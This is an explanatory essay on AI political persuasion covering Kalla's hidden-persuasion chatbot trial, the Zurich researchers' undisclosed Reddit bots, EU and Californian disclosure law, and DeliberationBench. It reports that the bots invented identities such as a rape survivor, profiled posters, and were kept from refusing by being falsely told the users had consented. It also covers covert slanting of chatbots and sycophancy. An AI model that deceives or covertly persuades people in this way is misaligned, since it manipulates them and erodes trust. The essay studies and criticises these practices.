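Researchers paid nearly all the participants in those experiments to have a political conversation. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that people used for their own purposes and that argued with them only when a particular policy came up. Its effect on opinions after eight weeks was about a tenth of that of one openly persuasive conversation.

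### The three groups

Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, preregistered the experiment and randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- *Hidden persuasion:* for eight weeks, people used a custom-built chatbot. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, it argued against the view they had held at the start, without telling them that it was trying to persuade them.
- *Ordinary use:* people used an unmodified chatbot.
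- *Open persuasion:* people used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to change their mind.

Hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The open conversation shows that these participants could change their minds about this policy, so stubborn participants or an unusually settled issue can't explain the small effect of hidden persuasion. The 21 points are also close to the 20 that chatbots gained on college tuition in the seven-model comparison Kalla co-wrote.

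The smaller estimate is uncertain. With about 1,050 people in each group, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 0.09 SDs, so the true effect could be zero or as much as 0.12 SDs. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow that range. Even 0.12 would be only a third of the open conversation's effect.

### Rare exposure, weak arguments or subtlety?

Rare exposure could explain the whole gap. If the 0.034 is an average over everyone in the group, as is usual in such experiments, it includes people who never mentioned the policy. If about 9% of the group were exposed to hidden persuasion, and it worked as well on them as the open conversation did, the average would be about 0.03 (0.09 × 0.36).

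Most people don't use chatbots to discuss economic policy. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 84.4% of 625 active ChatGPT users used AI assistants most often for productivity. They also cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which practical guidance, information and writing made up 77% of use. Some requests for information are about politics, but any one policy must account for a tiny share of them.

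An estimate of what a company could achieve by secretly slanting its chatbot on one policy should include users who never see the hidden argument, because people would seldom raise the policy outside an experiment either. But averaging over those users greatly understates how well the argument works on someone who reads it. Researchers could estimate that better by using the ordinary-use group as a comparison and including only the people in both groups who brought up the policy.

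Fading probably contributed too, because the chatbot could have made its arguments weeks before the final survey, whereas the open conversation came at the end. In Hackenburg and colleagues' UK experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. At that rate, a shift of 0.36 SDs would be about 0.14 SDs a month later, four times the effect Kalla found. So fading can't be the main explanation unless few people saw the arguments.

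Weak arguments are another possibility. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI argue with people about conspiracy theories they believed, and removed possible causes of its success one at a time. The AI still persuaded people when its replies were half as long, and when it sent a single tailored message. Its effect fell substantially only when it was told to persuade without facts or arguments. This suggests that a hidden persuader can succeed with a short reply that contains good reasons, but may achieve very little if it only slants its wording. The comparison is loose, though, because a belief about what happened may respond to facts more than a preference about economic policy does.

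Subtlety could mean either that Kalla's chatbot concealed its aim or that it argued gently. Concealment probably did not weaken the chatbot and, if anything, should have helped it. Costello and colleagues told some people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and this made no detectable difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure on 60 UK policy positions and found that disclosing the intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive. One version of the disclosure showed people the chatbot's exact instructions before the conversation.

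A more plausible explanation is that hidden persuasion has to be gentle. To remain unnoticed, a chatbot has to answer the question it was asked. It can't keep returning to the policy or spend ten minutes answering objections, so even people who raise the subject may see only one or two arguments. An open persuader can use the whole conversation to make its case.

The ordinary chatbot may also have changed some opinions. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that chatbots in spoken conversations shifted opinions even without instructions to persuade. If the same happened here, the 0.034 SDs is the effect the hidden instructions added to that of ordinary use. That is the right figure for judging what a manipulator would gain, but it doesn't show that everyday chatbot use has no effect on political opinions.

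Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. The small effect supports this conclusion if it was due to rare exposure or the need for restraint, since a real hidden persuader would face both. The support is less clear if the arguments were weak, because a better model or prompt could improve them.

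### Attention as the bottleneck

Simon similarly argues that, in political persuasion generally, being persuasive is the easy part for an AI, while getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because their participants have agreed to give their attention to long, information-filled conversations, may not hold their views strongly, and treat the AI as a trusted source by default.

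Tadepalli's best evidence comes from the US midterm elections of November 2026, when a few campaigns used chatbots to text with voters. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. Even if everyone who replied were as persuadable as the people in Kalla's open conversation, a gain of 21 percentage points would change about 360 minds, or 0.36% of the voters targeted.

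虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, similarly reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to chat with an AI about politics. The main obstacle seems to be getting people to start. Those who do may be fairly easy to keep talking, since participants in the UK experiments usually talked for longer than they had to.

Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Tadepalli cites the midterms, in which Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising but polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Advertisements aren't conversations, and too many other things affect an election to isolate the effect of the advertisements from these figures. Tadepalli also notes that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject drew much interest from real audiences. That report covers only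 operations that OpenAI caught, and a more successful one might be harder to catch.

Tadepalli concludes that persuasion in experiments does not carry over to the real world. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is more cautious, finding that real cases show that people are using AI for influence, but not how well it works. The lack of visible success is some evidence against large effects, but it can't rule out small ones.

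The bottleneck also affects some persuaders more than others. A campaign has to find voters and get them to reply, while a company that runs a popular chatbot already has its users' attention every day. Kalla's experiment tests the company's position. It suggests that having users' attention does little to help the company persuade them if they rarely turn it to the policy in question.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

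Chen, Kalla and colleagues tried to account for the cost of getting people's attention in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). In one experiment on attitudes to immigration, with 5,198 participants, some watched a video of a human advocate and others chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The chatbot told some of them that it was human and others that it was AI. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* reports that the chatbot and the video were about equally persuasive, both immediately and five weeks later. It made no difference whether the chatbot claimed to be human.

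The researchers then simulated what each method would cost a campaign. According to Simon, they estimated $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, and $100 for traditional methods. A $1 million budget would therefore persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 people with a chatbot, compared with 10,000 by traditional methods. Running a chatbot costs almost nothing per conversation, so this advantage, though real, is much smaller than one would expect.

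The cost per persuaded voter is roughly the cost of getting one person into a conversation, divided by the chance that it changes their mind. If a conversation costs $5 to arrange and changes one mind in ten, each persuaded voter costs $50. If arranging it costs $10, the figure doubles to $100 and the chatbot's advantage disappears. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the response rate, and a rate like the 1.7% in the midterms could easily make chatbots the more expensive option. But newer models are more persuasive than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would lower the cost.

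### How people judge campaigns that use AI

A campaign may also lose goodwill. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people each in the US and the UK to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue very important to them. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and whether the contact came from a human campaigner or an AI chatbot.

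In both countries, people found persuasive contact less acceptable and less beneficial than informational contact, saw it as a greater threat to their freedom to form their own opinions, trusted the organisation behind it less, and were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. Using an AI instead of a human had the same five effects in both countries, although the AI and the human were supposed to be doing the same job.

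Willingness to take part in the conversation was the exception. It was lower for persuasive contact only in the UK, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch do not report a consistent reduction for AI in either country. This complicates the argument about attention, because people might ignore a campaign's chatbot no more often than they ignore its volunteers. Perhaps few of them wanted to talk to any campaign. In the researchers' earlier German experiment, people were less willing to join a discussion that used AI, but joining a discussion is a bigger commitment than answering a message.

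These are judgements about an imagined encounter, and people may be more tolerant of a chatbot that turns out to be useful. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch reply that most people will hear about campaign chatbots in the news without ever talking to one, so first impressions matter in themselves. Their scenarios also told people that AI was being used and for what purpose. A chatbot that hides its persuasion avoids this disapproval until someone exposes it, but the reaction would then probably be much stronger. A company that slanted its chatbot as Kalla did would risk its users' trust for a gain of about one percentage point.

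### Close votes, other topics and public threads

One percentage point can still decide a close vote. Suppose 10 million people vote in a referendum, half of them use the same chatbot, and half of those users oppose the proposal. If hidden persuasion wins over 1% of these 2.5 million opponents, 25,000 votes change sides and the margin moves by 50,000, or 0.5% of all votes cast. According to 虎嗅网, small effects could also give a platform a lot of power if people come to rely on it for search, shopping and political information.

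However, the chatbot would have to push everyone in the same direction. Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so much of its effect on supporters and opponents would cancel out in a vote. The calculation also holds only if the effect is real and lasts until polling day. The possibility is a good reason to keep checking widely used chatbots for slant, but Kalla's estimate is too uncertain to show that hidden persuasion could swing even a close result.

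The experiment was also narrow, covering only one policy over eight weeks. People probably ask about candidates much more often in the last weeks of a campaign than about an economic policy in an ordinary month. They may also be easier to persuade on unfamiliar subjects, as the experiment on psychedelics in Massachusetts suggested. A chatbot could slant its answers on dozens of related issues at once, which would increase exposure without making any single answer look suspicious. Years of use might change opinions more than eight weeks did, though fading would reduce the cumulative effect. Repeating the experiment during an election, with several policies, would test most of these possibilities.

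Future systems may also be more persuasive than today's. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, expects AI to become much better at manipulation than any human, probably soon. Kalla's chatbot waited for politics to come up, so stronger arguments would not help such a system with users who never raise the subject. But a more capable system might also be better at steering conversations to politics, or at making people want to continue them.

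The attention argument is weakest in public discussions, where a bot doesn't need anyone to open a chat with it. It can reply to a post, and the author and anyone else reading the thread may see the reply. The 34 undisclosed accounts described in *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) posted more than 1,500 comments on Reddit, replying to people who had asked for counter-arguments but hadn't agreed to hear them from a bot. Tadepalli doubts that anonymous accounts change many minds and points to hundreds of fake ones that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China, but doesn't measure their effect. Kalla's result doesn't show whether public replies change minds either, because it comes from private conversations that users started themselves.

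## Undisclosed bots on Reddit's r/changemyview and the rules on disclosure

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview to test AI persuasion. The Reddit forum has almost 4 million users and bans undisclosed bots. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Some claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Some tailored their arguments to what another AI had guessed about the person they were answering. The researchers have stayed anonymous and decided not to publish a paper, so the extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* is the main record of their results.

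### How the bots worked

Every direct reply on r/changemyview must challenge at least part of the poster's opinion. Posters award a *delta* (∆) to comments that make them reconsider, whether they change their mind completely or only slightly. In the researchers' example, someone who wanted higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects gave one delta for "factors that I previously ignored" and another for the argument that all teachers should earn more.

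The researchers used the same procedure for each new post:

1. An LLM with web search discarded the post if answering it required knowledge of anything after 2023.
2. A program randomly assigned the post to one of three conditions.
3. In the personalised condition, another LLM read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
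4. LLMs wrote 16 possible replies.
5. An LLM judge picked the best one in a knockout tournament.
6. A researcher checked the reply for harmful content, and an account posted it after a random delay, typically of about 15 minutes.

In the *generic* condition, the models received only the post. In the *personalised* condition, they also received the guesses about the poster. The *community-aligned* condition used GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

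| Comments | Share that earned a delta (95% CI) | Share of regular users with a lower rate | Share of experts with a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 17% (12–23%) | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Personalised | 18% (13–25%) | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| Community-aligned | 9% (5–14%) | 88.9% | 75.4% |
| Human | 3% (2–3%) | | |

"Regular users" had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment, and "experts" had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year.

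The Decoder reports that the bots earned 137 deltas in total. Across 1,783 comments, that is a rate of 7.7%, less than half the rate in the generic and personalised conditions. These rates cover different sets of comments. The researchers wrote the abstract before the experiment ended, when they had commented on 1,061 posts, and they excluded the 583 posts that had since disappeared. If the three conditions were about equal in size, the comments on the remaining 478 posts earned roughly 70 deltas.

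Leaving out deleted posts makes some sense, because a poster who deletes a post within an hour has little time to award a delta. But posters who dislike being challenged may also be more likely to delete their posts, which would leave more receptive posters in the analysis. It is unclear from the abstract whether the researchers treated human comments the same way. If they didn't, this would inflate the bots' reported advantage.

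### Did the bots persuade better than people?

The researchers concluded that their bots surpassed "all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness". The experiment can't support this because the researchers randomized only which kind of AI comment a post received. The figure for humans comes from comments people wrote on their own, which differed from the bots' comments in several ways.

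The bots answered only posts that had passed the filter, and they answered early, while the poster was probably still reading. Each bot comment was also the best of 16 attempts, whereas the human average includes hasty, low-effort comments. The researchers addressed some of these differences by controlling for how soon a comment appeared, which didn't change the results, and by comparing the bots with experts, which excludes most of the half-hearted commenters. People had an advantage too, because they could choose posts on subjects they knew well. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) adds that some of the "human" commenters may also have been using AI, which would probably have narrowed the gap.

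The difference between 3% and 17% is probably too large for these problems to explain completely. But the bots could also lie about who they were, while most human commenters presumably told the truth about themselves. A person who invented a relevant life story for every thread might also earn more deltas. The experiment had no condition in which the bots had to be truthful, so nobody can tell how much of their success came from better arguments.

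The posters had also invited challenge, on a forum where posters publicly reward commenters who change their minds. This applies to both human and AI comments, so it doesn't explain the gap, but the 18% figure is weak evidence about people elsewhere, because most people on social media have not asked anyone to argue with them. The researchers also did not ask posters later whether their opinions had really changed.

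Outside researchers will probably never be able to check the results properly, because the Zurich team withdrew the study. Hackenburg and colleagues' randomised contests between AI and human persuaders, in which all participants gave informed consent, provide much better evidence for the general claim. The Reddit experiment shows that AI comments can persuade some posters in a real forum, but it is weak evidence of how much more persuasive they are than comments by people.

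The comparison among the three AI conditions is more reliable because the researchers randomised it. Personalised comments did about as well as generic ones (18% and 17%), which fits the earlier finding that information about a person adds little to an AI's persuasiveness. The profiling, one of the most intrusive parts of the experiment, seems to have achieved almost nothing. The community-aligned bot did worse, although it was trained on successful comments. This might be because all its replies came from one model, while the other two conditions used three (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B), which gave the judge more varied replies to choose from.

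### What the bots wrote

The moderators later released an archive of the bots' comments with Reddit's permission. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Kokil Jaidka and Saifuddin Ahmed used an LLM to label the tactics in 1,532 of the comments.

| Tactic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreeing with or correcting the other person | 93% |
| Agreeing or conceding a point | 73% |
| Citing outside sources, such as laws or research | 75% |
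| Citing personal experience | 65% |
| Appealing to what people generally believe or expect | 16% |
| Claiming authority from a position in an institution | 6% |
| Claiming formal qualifications | 4% |
| Referring to the identity of the other person or a group | 46% |
| Claiming an identity | 43% |

The 65% figure for personal experience is the most revealing, because an LLM has no life to draw on and the bots must have invented nearly all of these experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one bot that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have seen first-hand how talk of "men vs women" hurt vulnerable people. Another said it had been a surrogate mother, and used this to argue against a ban on paid surrogacy. The bots seldom claimed formal qualifications, although The Decoder found some that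 posed as doctors or lawyers.

These claims are a clear case of manipulation. A reader cannot check a stranger's memories the way they can look up a law or question an inference. People normally accept such testimony because they assume the speaker is sincere, and it would be cruel to ask a rape survivor for proof.

Jaidka and Ahmed also looked for reasoning that relies on mental shortcuts. In 44% of comments, the bot used a vivid case as evidence of how common something is. One bot, which claimed to work in tech, defended ordinary people's political judgement by saying it had met construction workers who understood social issues better than most analysts. In about 40% of comments, the bot judged how likely something was by how well it fitted a stereotype or a familiar story. In just 1%, it ignored a known statistic about how common something was.

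The researchers compared these figures with earlier studies of human comments on the forum, in which most comments made no claim to authority and agreement was about as common as disagreement. They conclude that the bots reversed this pattern. They may be right, but they did not code human comments from the same threads, which they agree would be a better comparison. The forum also requires direct replies to challenge the poster, so the high rate of disagreement is unsurprising.

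Some labels are very broad. Mentions of "teenagers" and "American tourists" counted as targeting someone's identity, so the 46% does not show how often a bot exploited what it had guessed about the poster. Two people checked how the model had labeled mental shortcuts and mostly agreed with it, but the researchers had used the same examples to improve the model's instructions, so it may be less accurate on other comments.

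The Decoder suggests that the false identities were part of the personalised condition, but the released archive can't confirm this because it doesn't show which condition each comment belonged to. It would be more useful to know whether comments with an invented identity earned more deltas than those without one. That comparison would not prove that the lies caused any difference, but it would be a first step towards separating the effect of the bots' arguments from the effect of their deception.

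### How the experiment came to light

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on March 17, 2025, after it had finished. The moderators announced it to the forum on April 26 in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). They wrote that they would have refused permission, and described the forum as "a decidedly human space". They asked the university for an apology, stronger oversight and a rule that researchers must get moderators' permission before interacting with users. They also asked it to advise against publication, because they feared that a paper would encourage similar experiments.

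The ethics committee had approved arguments based on people's values, but the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again, which was one of the moderators' complaints. One moderator told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*) that the moderators gladly help researchers who ask first, but could not accept people "actively manipulating members of the subreddit".

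Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit banned all the accounts and was preparing legal demands against the university and the researchers.

The university's ethics committee warned the researchers beforehand that the study would be "exceptionally challenging". It advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers broke the rules. After the moderators complained, the committee formally warned the project's leader but described the risks as minimal and opposed suppressing the results. Once the story became public, the university announced that the researchers had decided not to publish.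 It also said the committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities in advance.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify the experiment and that they had checked every comment for harm. According to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), they also argued that studies with consent can't show how people behave when they don't know that anyone is trying to persuade them, as would happen with a malicious bot.

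The researchers' checks seem to have been weak. They maintained that no comment argued for a harmful position, but The Decoder found a bot that argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. Another bot posed as a rape survivor, which they evidently didn't consider harmful. They also falsely told the profiling model that the Reddit users "have provided informed consent", presumably to stop it from refusing.

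### Could anything justify the lack of consent?

The researchers described their experiment as an ethical scenario because people on the forum ask for arguments against their own views. That is a reasonable defense of presenting users with counter-arguments. But users had asked for arguments from people, on a forum that promised to keep out undisclosed bots, and had not agreed to be influenced by a program that studied their posting history or invented a past for itself.

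Research ethics allows some studies without consent, and the bioethicist Samia Hurst sets out four conditions for them in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The study must carry no more risk than everyday life, be the only way to answer the question, and produce knowledge valuable enough to justify it. Researchers must also tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst adds that research in a community needs permission from whoever looks after it, just as researchers must ask a school before studying its pupils.

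On the first condition, Hurst thinks the study was probably not low-risk because the AI posed as a trauma therapist, though an ethics committee might not have foreseen this. Someone who confides in a counsellor and later learns that the counsellor was a program could be badly hurt.

The researchers' best argument concerns the second condition, because experiments with paid volunteers can't fully reproduce an ordinary thread in which nobody expects a bot. Still, other methods would have answered much of the question. OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, and Kalla's eight-week experiment later hid the persuasion from people who had at least joined a study. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suggested asking the forum's members in general terms whether they would accept some deceptive posts for research. If enough people agreed, researchers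 could limit the experiment to them without revealing when it would happen. The moderators would probably have refused, but the researchers should still have asked.

The third condition seems the hardest to meet. The design could not establish the main claim, because it had no fair comparison with people and no truthful bots. Deceiving people for a study is harder to justify when the study can show less. With a better design, it might have been harder to decide whether the deception was justified, although the moderators say they would object to even a well-designed study of this kind.

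As for the fourth condition, the researchers planned to tell the forum and contacted the moderators soon after the experiment ended. But an announcement on the forum can miss people who have left it, who may never learn that a bot changed their mind. Other people also read the comments, and nobody recorded who they were.

The damage to trust goes beyond the people the bots answered. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked on Bluesky whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Participants can't consent to this damage on behalf of everyone else, which is a good reason to require the moderators' permission as well as individual consent.

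The experiment exposed a real weakness in the forum, since anyone could have been running bots there, and this trust may already have been misplaced. But the researchers could have shown this with far fewer comments and without having bots pose as trauma survivors, and the experiment harmed the forum's members, who had no say in it. Several researchers told The Atlantic that it was worse than Facebook's notorious 2012 study, in which the company changed how much positive content people saw in their feeds to see whether it affected what they posted.

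### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, including some kinds of manipulation. The ban applies when a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and four other things are true:

- The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
- The system does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
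- They make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, so it covered only the last weeks of the experiment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended Article 5 to also ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, but these additions do not concern political persuasion.

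Article 5 of the AI Act almost certainly did not cover the Zurich experiment. The bots' invented identities were clearly deceptive, and some posters may have awarded deltas that they would not have awarded to a labelled AI. But it would be difficult to show that awarding a delta or slightly changing their opinion about teachers' pay caused them significant harm, as Article 5 requires. The Act also excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The harm requirement would make Article 5 hard to use against most political bots too, since a court would have to decide that changing someone's opinion or vote had harmed them.

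### The EU's duty to disclose

Article 50 addresses the problem more directly. Its first paragraph requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It has applied since August 2, 2026, well after the experiment. The 2026 amendment took effect a few days earlier and left this date in place. It did postpone the duties for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

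The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out the Commission's interpretation of the article. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the article authoritatively. The Commission lists bots on social networks among the systems that must disclose that they are AI. It also expects AI agents to disclose whom they are acting for, which could matter more to a reader than knowing that a comment came from an AI. The rules cover operators outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output, so being in Switzerland would not have been a defence.

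Article 50 of the EU AI Act would probably not have required the Zurich experiment's bots to identify themselves, even if it had already applied, because they were used for research. In a very similar example from the European Commission, researchers release an AI system to test whether people in spoken conversation can tell it apart from a human. They don't have to disclose that it is an AI, as long as they use it only for research.

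The exclusion does not affect ethical standards or data protection law. Data protection law may well have been the more relevant constraint, because the researchers inferred people's ethnicity and political orientation, which EU law protects especially strictly. Ethical standards are a weaker safeguard when an ethics committee can only give advice, as in Zurich.

A political campaign that ran the same bots today could not rely on the research exclusion. It might instead argue that people had reviewed the comments, because the Commission excludes AI text that people have "properly reviewed" and sent themselves as the main participants in the conversation. This defence should fail, because although the Zurich researchers reviewed every comment, the accounts were fictional characters and the researchers wrote none of the text. The Commission also warns operators not to use the mere possibility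 of human review to avoid disclosure. But if volunteers read AI-written replies and posted them from their own accounts, the campaign could plausibly argue that Article 50's first paragraph did not apply.

Another part of Article 50 might still apply to such a campaign. Organisations that use AI to write text "published to inform the public on matters of public interest" must disclose that they used AI, unless someone has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility for it. It is unclear whether a comment meant to win an argument counts as informing the public.

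### California's bot law

California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act has required some bots to disclose themselves since July 2019. At the time of the experiment, the law prohibited using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message, but only if the purpose was to sell something or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly disclosed that the account was a bot was not liable. The law defined a bot as an automated account whose posts were all, or nearly all, not the result of a person.

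California's bot disclosure law was already in force and had no exception for researchers, but it almost certainly did not apply. Some posters were probably in California, and the bots did mislead people about what they were. However, the researchers were trying to earn deltas, not to sell anything or influence an election. They could also have argued that the accounts were not legally bots, because a person approved each comment.

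Limiting disclosure rules to sales and elections protects a lot of harmless automated speech, but much political persuasion happens outside campaigns. A bot that posts arguments against immigration for two years without mentioning a candidate may affect an election more than one that posts appeals for votes in the final week. It would also be much harder to prove that the first bot was meant to influence a vote.

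### Can anyone enforce disclosure?

According to the researchers who ran the bots on r/changemyview, no user ever suggested that AI had written the comments, and the forum found out only because the researchers disclosed it. A hostile government or a dishonest campaign would not disclose its bots.

Reddit's own systems were better than its users at catching the accounts. The researchers started with 34, and within two weeks Reddit had hidden the posts of 21 of them from everyone else. Platforms can see when an account was created and whether several accounts share a connection, and Reddit may have reacted to signals like these without recognising the writing as AI. The other 13 accounts kept posting for months, and Reddit has since improved its automated detection, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

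Disclosure rules are hard to enforce from text alone. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), a study of 223,775 Reddit comments, used two detection programs, one of which could reliably recognise only GPT-4o's writing. The Zurich bots used three models, and a new bot's operator can switch to a model the detectors miss.

Even a good detector would wrongly flag many people's comments, because bot comments can be very rare. The 13 accounts posted 10 to 15 comments a day in total, on a forum that receives about 7,000. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI comments and wrongly flags only 1% of human ones. On a day with 12 AI comments, it would flag about 11 of them and 70 written by people, so about six out of seven flags would be false. Moderators could reduce the errors by judging accounts on many comments instead of one, but a bot could then argue with people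 before it was caught, and its operator could replace the account.

The AI Act gives platforms little reason to take on this work. The Commission encourages platforms to keep AI labels in place and help people recognise AI content, but it does not consider them responsible under Article 50 if they only host what others post. California's law also put no duty on platforms. Regulators therefore have to find the person behind an account, who may be anonymous and in another country.

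Disclosure rules are still worth having because they deter organisations with a reputation and money to lose. A party, charity or AI company can't easily run thousands of secret conversations if a single employee could expose them and bring a large fine. Labelling an agent as AI also doesn't necessarily make it useless, since the moderator version of ArgumentBot still widened discussions when its name included "AI".

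A label would also have made much of the Zurich bots' approach unworkable, because an account marked as AI can't credibly claim to have survived a rape or worked in a shelter, though it can still cite a law or a study. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure is not enough and that independent auditors should examine how AI systems make themselves seem credible. Audits would help with labelled agents that cite misleading evidence, but auditors would struggle as much as regulators to find undeclared bots.

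## DeliberationBench and the conspiracy experiments: political bias and false claims

Telling people that they are talking to an AI does not tell them whether it favours one side or gets its facts right. An operator may have slanted it deliberately, but ordinary chatbots can also change people's opinions without being instructed to. It is hard to judge whether such changes are for the better, because people who disagree about a wealth tax, for example, will also disagree about which changes of opinion are improvements. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *DeliberationBench* by comparing the changes with those that follow a well-organised discussion among citizens.

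### Do chatbots move people the way deliberation does?

A *deliberative poll* surveys a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. Hewitt and colleagues drew 65 questions from four such polls, in which 2,460 Americans took part between 2019 and 2023. Twenty-nine of the questions are about US policy, such as whether to tax wealth or end most postal voting. The other 36 are about chatbots, such as how human-like they should be.

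The researchers then had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three-quarters discussed one of 12 topics from the polls, and the rest, a control group, talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. In them, the models were not told to persuade, only to avoid revealing their name or maker.

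For each question, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change of opinion after a conversation with the average change in the original poll. The two tended to go in the same direction, both on US policy (p = 0.02) and on chatbots (p = 0.01). These p-values mean the association is unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure how strong it is.

The control group showed no significant association (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26), which suggests that the association came from discussing the topic. But this group was only a third as large, so its averages were noisier and a real association would have been harder to detect. A direct test of the difference between the two groups would be better evidence.

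The researchers found no significant overall difference in how the six models changed opinions, although participants liked some models much more than others and rated GPT-5 lower than the rest on most questions. The lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that the models have the same influence. Each model discussed each topic with about 43 people, so the experiment could have missed small or moderate differences.

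### Why the parties did not move closer together

Polarisation fell in the polls but not after the conversations with chatbots. In the polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (p = 0.02). After the conversations, it was almost unchanged (+0.03, p = 0.71). The overall spread of opinions fell by 0.13 points in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the conversations, though that rise was not significantly different from the control group's (p = 0.07).

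Deliberation may not have caused all of the polls' reduction in spread. Goyal and colleagues studied two large deliberative polls, including the 2023 forum on chatbots that DeliberationBench uses, and found that opinions also converged among people who only answered the surveys. This convergence probably doesn't explain the smaller gap between the parties, because random changes in individual answers mostly cancel out in a party's average.

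Hewitt and colleagues suspect *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear, but did not test this. A simpler explanation is that people in a deliberative poll meet supporters of the other party, while these participants talked only to a chatbot. The suggested opening message asked the chatbot to help them explore their own views, so many participants may never have encountered the other side's views. Giving some participants a chatbot that presents the polls' briefing materials would help distinguish these explanations.

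### Is a deliberative poll the right standard?

This standard is attractive mainly because people can accept it without agreeing on policy. Supporters and opponents of a wealth tax may both think that balanced information and discussion are a fair way to change someone's mind. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge that the standard relies on the assumption that opinions in deliberative polls change mainly because of new information, reflection and discussion.

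That assumption is plausible but not certain, because people may also just follow the rest of their group. Someone also has to write the briefing materials and choose the experts. People in a different random sample might have changed their minds differently, and Kroner Dale and colleagues have to assume that the difference would not have been dramatic.

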